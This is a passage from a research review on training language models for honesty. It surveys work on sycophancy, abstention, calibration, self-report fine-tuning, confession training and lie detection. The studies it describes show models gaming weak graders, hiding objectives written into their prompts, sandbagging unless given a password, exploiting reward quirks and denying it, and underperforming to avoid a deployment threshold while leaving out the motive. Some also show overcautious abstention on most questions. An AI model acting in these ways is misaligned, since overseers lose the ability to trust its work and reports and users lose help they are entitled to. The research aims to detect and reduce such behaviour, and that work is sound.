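The effect carried over to three other question sets and, more surprisingly, to school mathematics problems, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. An older method labels a question "I don't know" only if 256 sampled answers are all wrong, then trains on those labels. With that method, the model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems, and its right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. That model would probably score very well on a lying test that doesn't penalise evasion, though it would have learned little more than to decline.

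Good abstention under this rule does not require good calibration either. The model only has to answer when its chance of being right is above 50% and abstain when it is below. It could put 99% confidence on every question it has a 55% chance of getting right and still earn the highest possible reward. Wei and colleagues grouped replies by the model's confidence and found far fewer confident errors after training, but their main results do not include a measure of calibration error or any test of lying, sycophancy or self-report.

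### Training sycophancy away

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five models to hold their position under pressure, with part of the reward aimed at resisting appeals to authority. It then tested the models on forms of pressure that the training had not included. Sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points when the user hinted at an answer in the question. It fell by only 0 to 4 points when the user challenged an answer the model had already given, and by 2 to 7 points on tests of whether the model judged work according to whose it was. The size of the transfer depended heavily on the test even within sycophancy resistance, as one would expect if sycophancy is several behaviours, which the checkpoint studies suggested.

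*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) looked at a related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers found features in the internal activity of three Qwen3.5 models that were associated with sycophantic replies, and added those features while training the models on sycophantic data. This limited how much sycophancy the models learned, and the effect lasted after the researchers stopped adding the features. Presumably the models had less to learn from the training because they were already in a sycophantic state.

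Refusal of plain harmful requests did not consistently improve. But ordinary training on the sycophantic data had made the models worse at refusing when a user applied pressure, and some versions of the method restored that ability. This benefit appeared on a refusal test that included social pressure, so it could reflect resistance to pressure rather than a broader change in character. Refusal is not one of the four honesty components, but the result shows how much a conclusion about transfer can depend on whether the second test shares a feature with the first.

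Canale's add-ons against sycophancy did face a test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, and barely changed the rate of false answers.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic worsens its calibration. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, then compared its calibration with that of the original model and of a copy given neutral supervised training. The sycophantic model was more overconfident, mainly in its high-confidence answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

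The training may have been too weak to test the idea. In a check beforehand, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the researchers describe strong resistance to the new behaviour during training. If the model barely became sycophantic, one would expect only a small change in calibration, whether or not sycophancy and calibration share a source. The neutral copy is also an imperfect control, because it had supervised training and the sycophantic model had reinforcement learning.

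### Ten failures, ten separate repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest set of single-behaviour experiments. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten failures, one at a time. Four concern honesty (sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty), and the rest include jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the scores. The agents never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model to write training data.

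The score is the share of possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had several tests, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed, so a method gets zero if any one test shows no improvement.

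On Qwen3.5-2B, the best method for reducing sycophancy closed a geometric mean of 26.4% of the gap across three tests. It built a less sycophantic teacher by shifting a copy of the model's internal states away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the teacher. The method closed 67.7% of the gap on giving unbiased feedback and 33.3% on judging whether a user had behaved badly. These figures imply that it closed only about 8% on the third test, which checks whether a user's stated view changes the model's answers. When the researchers allowed only ordinary supervised training, the feedback test improved by 37% to 41%, while the test about users' conduct improved by less than 2%.

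**Deception.** On Gemma 2 2B, the best method closed 82% of the gap on three parts of MASK. The agents collected the model's own answers to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt added pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. They also trained it to correct false statements planted in other examples, and to accept true statements planted in matching examples with the same wording, so that it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

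The gain was smaller in a more open-ended audit, in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model over three turns. A judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the average rating for deception fell from 7.5 to about 5.7. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well, at 5.4, so the further gains on MASK did not make the model more honest in the audit.

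To reduce hallucination, the agents trained Llama 3.2 3B not to make claims that a supplied document doesn't support. The winning model beat the original on a test of whether summaries agree with their sources, which the agents had never optimised. To reduce concealed uncertainty, they trained Olmo 3 7B on several tests at once, including calibration error and AbstentionBench. That model also improved on science questions from a new source, but the result cannot show whether training calibration improves abstention, or the reverse, because the agents optimised both together.

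The improvements are somewhat inflated, because each reported method is the best of many and is compared with the untrained model, not with a matched control. More importantly for transfer, Chen and colleagues tested each method only on the failure it was meant to repair. They point out that a method could cause a different failure without the score showing it. They also chose the extra test for each failure to involve the same mechanism as the training tests, so success on it doesn't count as transfer to another component. The four repairs can't be compared with each other either, since each used a different model.

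Part of any gain the deception model made on a sycophancy test would come from direct training, because its training data include users who want to hear something false. Training against one benchmark can also be too narrow to improve results on closely related ones. When agents optimised only one test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It widened the gap by 11.9% on a second test of the same failure and closed only 2.0% of it on a third.

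Chen and colleagues also ran the agents for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The audits scored ten behaviours together, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. All ten improved under 116 of the 340 scored methods on GLM-4-32B and 141 of the 227 on Qwen2.5-72B. This shows that the repairs are largely compatible, but not that repairing one behaviour improves another, because the agents were working on all ten.

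These joint runs do show how caution can raise several honesty scores together. On GLM-4-32B, the method with the highest raw score closed 49% of the gap on deception, 65% on sycophancy and 74% on concealing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that passed every check closed 23%, 17% and 43% of the same gaps. Without the refusal check, the larger rise in all three scores could easily have been mistaken for a general gain in honesty.

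### The cells that remain empty

The clearest measurement of a second honesty component in these experiments is the change in calibration after sycophancy training, which was not statistically significant. The table separates transfer to a new test of the trained behaviour from results on another component. An empty cell is not evidence that the components are independent. Several of the teams have published their code, so others could retrain the same models and run MASK or a sycophancy test on them.

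| Study | Trained behaviour | Untrained components measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Predicting whether it knows the answer | None | Partial transfer to new tasks, with poor calibration |
| Yang and colleagues, *Alignment for Honesty* | Abstention | None; lying and calibration set aside | Abstention transferred to new questions, with more needless refusals |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Calibration | None in the main experiments | Calibration transferred to medical questions but not to common-sense ones |
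| Wei and colleagues | Abstention | None in the main experiments, apart from a rough look at confidence | Fewer wrong answers on new question sets and in mathematics |
| *Pressure, What Pressure?* | Sycophancy resistance | Results concern other forms of sycophancy | Falls of 0 to 17 points, depending on the form |
| *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* | Limiting learned sycophancy | Refusal, which is not an honesty component | No consistent gain on plain requests; some recovery under pressure |
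| Canale | Sycophancy resistance | False answers on TruthfulQA, which can be honest mistakes | Change of 2 points or less, with no matched control |
| *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* | Sycophancy, deliberately increased | Calibration | Worse, but not significantly |
| Chen and colleagues | Sycophancy resistance | Never tested | 26.4% of the gap closed on sycophancy tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Non-deception | Never tested | 82% of the gap closed on MASK |
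| Chen and colleagues | Avoiding unsupported claims | Never tested | Improvement on a new test of the same failure |

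## Training models to report their own errors

Unlike training for calibration, abstention or sycophancy resistance, training for accurate self-report changes what a model says about its answers afterwards, so it can succeed without improving the answers themselves. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and admits to 2 of the 20 when asked. If training raises the admissions to 19, the self-reports become much more accurate, but the model still cheats on 20 tasks. A transfer experiment therefore has to measure the model's behaviour as well as its reports.

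### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), which trains a model on short dialogues to say truthfully whether its last answer was wrong. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, and put every question into two dialogues. For example, a user asks for the term for the death of cells due to injury or disease, and then asks whether the assistant was telling the truth. In one dialogue, the assistant answers "necrosis" and then says yes. In the other, it answers "apoptosis", which is wrong, and then says that it was not telling the truth. They then trained GPT-4.1 on both assistant replies in all 770 dialogues, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

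The tests looked very different. The model worked through four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with a hidden objective in its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. While booking flights for conference visitors, it had to choose American Airlines even though those flights cost far more. While organising a day trip, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In the other two tasks, it worked as an AI tutor and had to get the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link. The system prompt also included an instruction to keep the objective secret. For comparison, the model also did the same tasks without a hidden objective.

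After each run, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective. They scored the replies with

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision P is the share of admissions that were true, and recall R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. A model that admits 97 of 100 hidden objectives and falsely claims to have one in 1 of 100 ordinary runs has an F1 of 0.98. A model that always says yes scores 0.67 if half the runs have a hidden objective. Untrained GPT-4.1 denied having an objective every time and scored 0. After SRFT, the average over the four tasks was 0.98, and the model made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

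Scores depended on the wording of the question. Questions about whether the model had been transparent or had complied with its guidelines gave scores between 0.81 and 0.89. Two questions about whether its replies were harmful gave 0.32 and 0.55, less than a model would get by always saying yes. Some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, are not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

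They then asked for the content of each objective, which they had divided into three details, such as the name of the airline. They counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, it made no difference if the model was given an innocent cover story to offer instead.

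This is transfer within one honesty component, since the trained and tested behaviours are both self-reports, but trivia questions and long tasks are very different. The result is also relevant to non-deception, because a model that denies an objective written in its own prompt is lying under pressure. Li and colleagues did not test whether the model lied less about anything else, or whether its calibration or sycophancy changed.

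The model achieved its hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and SRFT did not significantly change this. The trained tutor still tried to get the user's email address but was more likely to admit it when questioned.

### Why the admissions spread

Li and colleagues compared the trained model mainly with untrained GPT-4.1, but one of their follow-up experiments has a nearly matched control. They chose questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The model evidently believed these answers. One training set taught it to call its most common wrong answer false and the correct answer true. In the other, the yes and no replies were swapped, so it learned to affirm what it believed.

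Transfer to hidden objectives mostly disappeared when the admissions were factually correct, and largely returned when they matched the model's beliefs. Both sets used the same questions and format, so practice with the dialogues cannot explain the difference. Something about matching reports to beliefs seems to carry over, which is closer to honesty than to accuracy.

Training on the false answers also mattered. When Li and colleagues put the wrong answers in the dialogues but trained only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. Adding an instruction to give a false answer restored part of the effect. They suggest that learning to answer falsely makes a model less inclined to admit errors, which gives training on the admissions more to correct. In support of this, a model trained only on the first replies judged its own answers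 correctly 72% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model.

These results partly fit the persona account of Marks and colleagues, in which training teaches a model what sort of character would write the training text. If the prompt already asks for an admission, the admission is weak evidence about the character. Consistent with this, adding an instruction to admit factual mistakes during SRFT reduced transfer, and on two tasks the model revealed nothing. A prompt describing an assistant who values honesty above all else increased the details revealed on two tasks. But the account also predicts that a prompt telling the model to insist it was right should have had the largest effect, because every admission then went against instructions, and this prompt helped on only one task.

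The system prompt told the model to keep its objective secret, so the model might also have confessed because it had become less obedient. Li and colleagues checked this with 247 cases, none involving lies, in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt in 72% of cases, and the SRFT model did so in 61%. The drop came from training on false answers, which the transfer also depended on. The drop seems too small to explain a rise in F1 from 0 to 0.98, but ruling out disobedience would take a test in which confessing breaks no instruction.

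SRFT also made the model less truthful. It gave false answers to 39% of 400 held-out questions like those in training, then correctly reported whether its answer was true 96% of the time. Its scores on three hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and expert knowledge did not change significantly.

A developer could avoid these drawbacks by leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a separate SRFT copy that sees the transcript. Li and colleagues tried this with transcripts from GPT-4.1 without SRFT. The copy's F1 on the direct question was 0.90 instead of 0.98, and it no longer resisted the cover stories.

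### Where the wrong answers come from

In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove the false answers without losing the transfer. They reasoned that a model trained on mistakes it already makes would not learn new ones. They call training text on-policy if the model produced it and off-policy if it came from outside. By that definition, the original SRFT data were off-policy, although Li and colleagues had used "on-policy" more loosely, for errors that the model learned to make during training.

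Chaurasia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then built an off-policy training set, in which the wrong answers were options GPT-4.1 never chose, and an on-policy set, in which they were GPT-4.1's own mistakes. Both sets used the same questions, dialogue format and training settings. A multiple-choice version had 1,188 dialogues on 594 questions, and a free-form version had 976 dialogues on 488 questions.

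The first test put the trained models under pressure to conceal a mistake. The researchers filled in an answer for the model, right half the time and wrong half the time, and told it in the system prompt to argue for that answer and hide any error. They then asked whether the answer was truthful. The score, which they call discrimination, is

$$\text{discrimination}=\text{confession rate when wrong}-\text{confession rate when right}.$$

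A model that confesses to everything or to nothing scores 0. The off-policy model scored 48, and the on-policy model scored 5, about the same as untrained GPT-4.1. The test used 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to about 10 points. The 43-point gap is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of questions, though another training run might give a different result.

The on-policy training had some effect. When told only to defend the answer, the untrained model no longer confessed reliably, but both trained models still did. The on-policy model failed only when the instruction also told it to conceal the mistake.

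The gap was wider on the two tutoring tasks with hidden objectives. The off-policy model scored close to the maximum when asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, and it was the only version that reliably described its objective in reply to open-ended questions. The on-policy model did much worse on both kinds of question.

On short factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the off-policy model was wrong 48% of the time and the on-policy model 11%. The original SRFT model was wrong 43% of the time, so the high error rate was not unique to the new data.

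The post gives two error rates for untrained GPT-4.1 on these questions, "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9% in the results. The lower rate may come from the replies the researchers used to choose the questions, and the higher one from a fresh attempt, but they do not explain the difference. On-policy training raised the error rate by 2 points from the higher baseline or 11 from the lower one, and off-policy training raised it by 39 or 48.

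These errors matter for non-deception as well as accuracy. GPT-4.1 could answer the questions correctly before training, and the original SRFT model could usually identify its false answers, so many of the off-policy model's errors were probably statements that it represented as false. The first half of the training dialogues taught it to make such statements, so this is not transfer between components. A developer using the method would still get a model that reports its errors more accurately but asserts more falsehoods.

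### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first tested whether on-policy training transferred poorly because the model believed its own mistakes. If so, the training would teach it to disown answers it thought were right, much like the factually correct admissions that failed to transfer in the earlier work. They made two more on-policy training sets, matched for difficulty. One used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave rarely, with an average probability of 0.13, and the other used its most probable wrong answers, with an average of 0.65. If belief were the problem, the set with the rare mistakes should have transferred better. But the models trained on the two sets scored almost the same on detecting hidden objectives, and both scored far below the off-policy model.

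The other explanation was that on-policy training had only taught the model to reject its own answers. To test this, the researchers asked each model whether wrong answers that it tended to give, and wrong answers that it never gave, were correct. Both models rejected 89% of the answers they never gave. The on-policy model rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, and the off-policy model rejected 27%. If the explanation were right, the on-policy model should have rejected its own wrong answers more often than the unfamiliar ones, but it rejected them about half as often.

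Chaurasia and colleagues now suspect that training transfers a tendency to give reports that agree with the model's beliefs, as judged from its behaviour. This fits the earlier experiment on the hardest questions but is hard to reconcile with the results on weakly held mistakes, since GPT-4.1 usually gave a different answer to those questions. Because belief is judged from behaviour, an answer the model never gives has a belief score close to zero, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a complete lack of belief from the effect of the answer coming from outside the model.

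Another possibility is that the off-policy dialogues teach the model to confess to lies, while the on-policy dialogues teach it to admit honest mistakes. In the original experiments, transfer largely depended on training the model to give answers it could tell were false. A model that denies a hidden objective is also saying something it knows is false, so practice at confessing to lies might be closer to the test than practice at admitting mistakes.

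All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed. The comparison of weak and strong beliefs was small and used one evaluation. Because GPT-4.1 is a closed model, the researchers could not examine its internals to check what it represented as true.

### Confessions with a separate reward

SRFT trains the model on example admissions. OpenAI instead uses reinforcement learning to reward honest reports, and keeps that reward separate from the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes applying this method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating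 earns a good confession score and does not reduce the reward for the answer.

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used confession training 25% of the time, on separate examples from those that rewarded task performance.

In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, apparently to convince the grader that it has followed the rule. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the word counts.

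OpenAI tested the model on tasks that it had not trained on and that tend to provoke scheming, cheating, disobeying instructions and hallucination. Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

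According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error that the model had not noticed. Rewarding honesty can make a model more willing to report what it knows, but it does not necessarily improve the model's knowledge of itself. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own habits badly, and may have needed both more willingness to report and better self-knowledge.

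A later analysis, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. It found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the misconduct as the reason it had failed an objective. Before training, it had more often said it was unsure.

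The exception was a test in which the model had a reason to underperform, because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Most of these cases were borderline, but they show that a model can report its conduct correctly while leaving out the motive.

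### Why a model might confess honestly

Barak and colleagues argue that although the model that scores confessions can be fooled, telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick has the higher expected reward. When asked to confess, the model could deny the trick, with a 50% chance of fooling the judge again. It could also point to the line of code that contains the trick, which a judge can easily check. Honesty has the higher expected reward when v, the chance that the judge accepts a true confession, is greater than h, the chance that it accepts a false denial.

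They tested this on word-count tasks like the chef's letter. A judge too weak to count words reliably scored both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, and its true performance fell. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to comply.

The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to detect. A judge can check an admission by looking at the evidence the model supplies, but a denial gives it nothing specific to check. To catch a false denial, the judge has to find the fault itself, which can be as hard as grading the original answer. In such cases h could be close to 1, and the model would gain little by being honest. The word-count task is a favourable test because the violation is obvious once someone points it out.

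In the same experiment, the model's reports improved while its answers got worse. The weak judge, not the confession training, caused the worse answers, but confession training did not prevent them. OpenAI compared the confession-trained model with a control that had the same training without confessions. It does not claim in either of its posts that the main answers became more honest, and it says in both that confessions expose misconduct without preventing it.

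### Recognising one's own lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which came from a research programme at Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn from some of its lies to recognise others. They collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings designed to provoke lies. The models made false statements while playing a role, denied abilities they had, gave in to users, or explained a choice without mentioning the hint that had caused it.

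The researchers labelled lies much as MASK does. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases where the neutral answer and the answer under pressure conflicted, and changed about a quarter of the labels, so even the researchers often found it hard to tell a lie from confusion.

Before any training, Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied. They scored how well the answers separated lies from truthful replies using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the lie and the wording. All the models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself.

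They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer yes or no when asked whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types. On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model with a good prompt. Neither longer training nor combining more kinds of lies in the training data closed the gap.

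The limited transfer that occurred was between similar tasks. Training on one form of sycophancy helped with other forms. Training on cases where the model denied being able to work with ASCII art helped with cases where it pretended to be bad at chess. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role, and training on other lies barely helped with detecting deliberate underperformance. This looks more like recognising familiar situations than recognising deceit.

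Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If a star next to an option led the model to choose it, the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. Second, some of the labelled lies may be automatic reactions rather than attempts to mislead. Third, a role may change what the model believes while it plays the role, in which case the label is wrong.

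These results seem to conflict with the wide transfer from SRFT, but differences between the experiments could explain this. The SRFT tests concerned an objective written in the prompt, so the model could easily know about it and only had to be willing to disclose it. To report many of the lies here, the model had to work out why it had given an answer. The lies also came mostly from the models themselves, and Chaurasia and colleagues found that a model's own errors make poor training data for transfer. The researchers here used smaller models and trained only a one-token verdict. They did not measure whether the trained models went on to lie less.

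### Explaining one's own sycophancy

A more specific kind of self-report identifies what caused an answer. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to report its own sycophancy. In one task, the model is given an exam question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and has to report whether and how its answer would change without the hint. In another, it judges a person's behaviour in a Reddit story and has to report how its verdict would change without an instruction that frames the story. In a third, it has to report how a user's stated role, such as kindergarten teacher, affects whether it refuses a request.

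The correct explanations came from running the original model with and without the hint or other cue. During training, however, the model's behaviour can change, and the explanations then describe a model that no longer exists. To limit this, the researchers minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(e\mid q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the correct explanation e for a question q about the model's behaviour. The second penalises changes in the model's answers y to ordinary inputs x, measured as the distance between the original model's probabilities $p_0$ and the current model's probabilities $p$. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

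The model's answers still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed to match. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B in both cases. According to the training label, removing the hint changes the answer, but the trained model tends to say, correctly, that its answer would not change. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better.

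Guo and colleagues also tested whether the answer and the explanation share a mechanism. They copied internal activity from one prompt to another and measured the effect on each. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to use much the same information to answer and to explain its answer.

In a further test, the researchers mixed in training on empathetic dialogue, which makes models more sycophantic. The explanations tracked the resulting changes even though the training included no new explanations for them. A model can keep describing its sycophancy as its behaviour shifts, which is useful for monitoring but does not make it less sycophantic. The penalty also hinders improvement because it keeps the model near its original behaviour, including its sycophancy.

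The experiment provides little evidence about transfer between honesty components. Guo and colleagues trained each model on one task and did not test whether learning to explain answers to hinted questions helps a model explain its refusals. They also did not test calibration or lying.

### A reporter that leaves the answers alone

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers the user. The system then switches it on and inserts a prompt asking for a review, and the persona writes one and marks the answer as a pass or a fail. The system deletes the review before the conversation continues. The persona cannot affect the answers, so any improvement is entirely in the reports.

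The main test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and never to admit it. For example, the system favoured replies that mention a country's population in brackets. Because the quirks are fictional, an outside reader cannot easily tell that such a reply is an exploit. The untrained persona prompts never got the model to admit an exploit. With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the exploiting replies and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, an overall accuracy of 96.0%.

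An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B that read the same replies flagged 46.1% of the exploiting ones and passed 98.3% of the clean ones. The persona had two advantages in this comparison, since it was trained as a reviewer and shared the knowledge of the model it reviewed. Its written reviews suggest that the shared knowledge mattered, because many named the fictional quirks, which did not appear in the persona's training data.

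Other results suggest broad transfer between types of misconduct. Dietz and colleagues trained one persona without examples about cheating on rewards or sycophancy, and it also reached 96.0%. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on topics in the training data and 90.6% on new ones. They trained each 70B version once and reported results from the best of two to four review prompts, so the figures may be slightly high.

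Unlike in the SRFT follow-up, overall accuracy did not depend on whether the training replies came from the reward-exploiting model or the ordinary Llama. But the two comparisons differ, because the SRFT follow-up varied whether the model made a particular mistake, while here even the outside data consisted of real misconduct by a closely related model, under prompts that encouraged it.

The one topic that did not transfer was invented statistics, which the persona was very bad at reporting unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may know when it is flattering a user or exploiting a reward, but may not represent a number it invents as false. This is a natural boundary between honesty components. Reporting seems to carry over from one kind of known misconduct to another, but reporting a fabrication depends on the model knowing what it doesn't know, as calibration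 and abstention do.

### From better reports to better conduct

Penalising a model for what it confesses, in the hope of improving its conduct, could make its reports less honest. ML Safety Newsletter points out that such training favours models that behave well, but equally favours models that misbehave and deny it. A model loses little by confessing because its confession is rewarded separately. People can still act on the reports in other ways, for instance by withdrawing a model that confesses to cheating or by fixing the tests it learned to exploit.

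If a single disposition underlies the honesty components, training a model to admit errors should make it less deceptive even when nobody penalises its conduct. In the SRFT experiments, the rate at which models pursued hidden objectives did not change, but this seems to be only weak evidence against a single disposition. The system prompt had ordered the model to pursue those objectives, so it may have been obeying instructions more than showing a tendency to deceive. A better test would give a confession-trained model and its control the same MASK pressure prompts and the same user pushback, without asking either to confess, and compare their answers.

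Transfer may be easier in the other direction. Dietz and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary chats also improved its self-reports.

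## Training on broad honesty and good-conduct data

Developers can also train a model on a wide range of honest or well-behaved replies, instead of just one honesty behaviour, and then score it on tests that other researchers built for other purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a large experiment of this kind.

### Five ways for Claude to lie

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods for making a dishonest model honest, using five settings where a Claude model lies. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whereas MASK's definition also requires an intent to mislead.

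| Setting | Model | How the model lies |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Makes false statements that suit a role in its system prompt |
| Harm Pressure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to plan harm |
| Secret Side Constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained to lie | Obeys an encrypted instruction, then denies knowing about it |
| Password Lock | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained to underperform | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
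| Auditing game | Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to hide a goal | Exploits invented biases in its reward system and denies any such goal |

The researchers did not let any method use correct answers, labelled lies or other information from the five settings, because they thought honesty matters most where developers cannot check the truth themselves. Methods could use honest replies on unrelated subjects, so any improvement had to transfer from those replies rather than come from learning new facts.

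For three settings, a second Claude model that knew the truth judged each reply. For Harm Pressure and Password Lock, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the condition that provokes the lie. They kept only questions that the original model got right at least 75% of the time without that condition. The treated model counted as honest on a question if its accuracy with the condition was at most 20 points below the original model's accuracy without it.

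### Training on confessions

The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write about 10,000 system prompts that push an assistant to deceive people. One describes an automotive adviser who must play down critical safety faults. In the "Goals" half of the training data, a user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and the assistant says yes and describes them. In the "Follow-up" half, the assistant has already told a driver with grinding brakes that the noise is normal. The user asks whether that advice was honest, and the assistant admits that it minimised a serious problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote the honest replies, after receiving a hidden instruction to be truthful.

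The original models' honesty rate averaged 27% across the five settings. Fine-tuning on this data raised it to 52%, and adding a prompt that described a special mode containing only honest text raised it to 65%. Other methods helped less, including steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal activity.

Three of the five models had received extra training in lying or underperforming, and any further training might have undone it. To check this, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on code, ordinary instructions and web text. The honesty data had a clearly larger effect than any of these.

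The training examples are all self-reports, in which the assistant describes either its instructions or its previous reply, whereas MASK and Harm Pressure test a model's statements about the world. Fine-tuning combined with prompting reached an honesty rate near or above 80% on both, which is some of the most direct evidence that training accurate self-report can improve non-deception. SRFT made GPT-4.1 less truthful, probably because it also trained the model to give wrong answers, while the researchers here trained on honest replies.

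The MASK result is the weaker evidence. MASK, like the Goals data, uses system prompts that give the model a reason to deceive, so a model could improve on it just by learning to disregard such prompts. Evasive replies can also pass, as they do under MASK's own scoring.

Harm Pressure avoids both problems. The prompts contain no instruction to deceive, and the researchers began each reply with an opening bracket, which forced the model to pick an answer. But they had kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly under pressure, so Claude's starting score was 0% by construction and could only rise. The result also has a drawback, because an honest answer here gives accurate help to someone who has announced a harmful plan, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether a false answer would be better in such cases.

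The Goals half of the data alone gave the largest gain in honesty, while the Follow-up half alone was best for lie detection, where the model reads a transcript and judges whether it contains false statements. The models already recognised their own lies fairly well before any treatment, with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method raised this only to 0.88, so a model can learn to lie less without getting much better at spotting lies.

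Wang and colleagues also tried to confine honesty to a separate mode. They trained the model to answer truthfully whenever a marker in the prompt called for "honest-only" output, and hoped that this mode would have none of the assistant's dishonest habits. But the model still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training in that mode made the ordinary assistant more honest. The modes did not separate even when the researchers trained the ordinary assistant to lie at the same time, or trained the honest mode to write in a strange style full of ASCII art. This unintended spread fits the idea of a shared disposition better than that of narrow, situation-specific rules. However, the two modes belonged to one model and faced the same kinds of prompt, so they were much more alike than confessions and calibration are.

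### Where the honesty training fell short

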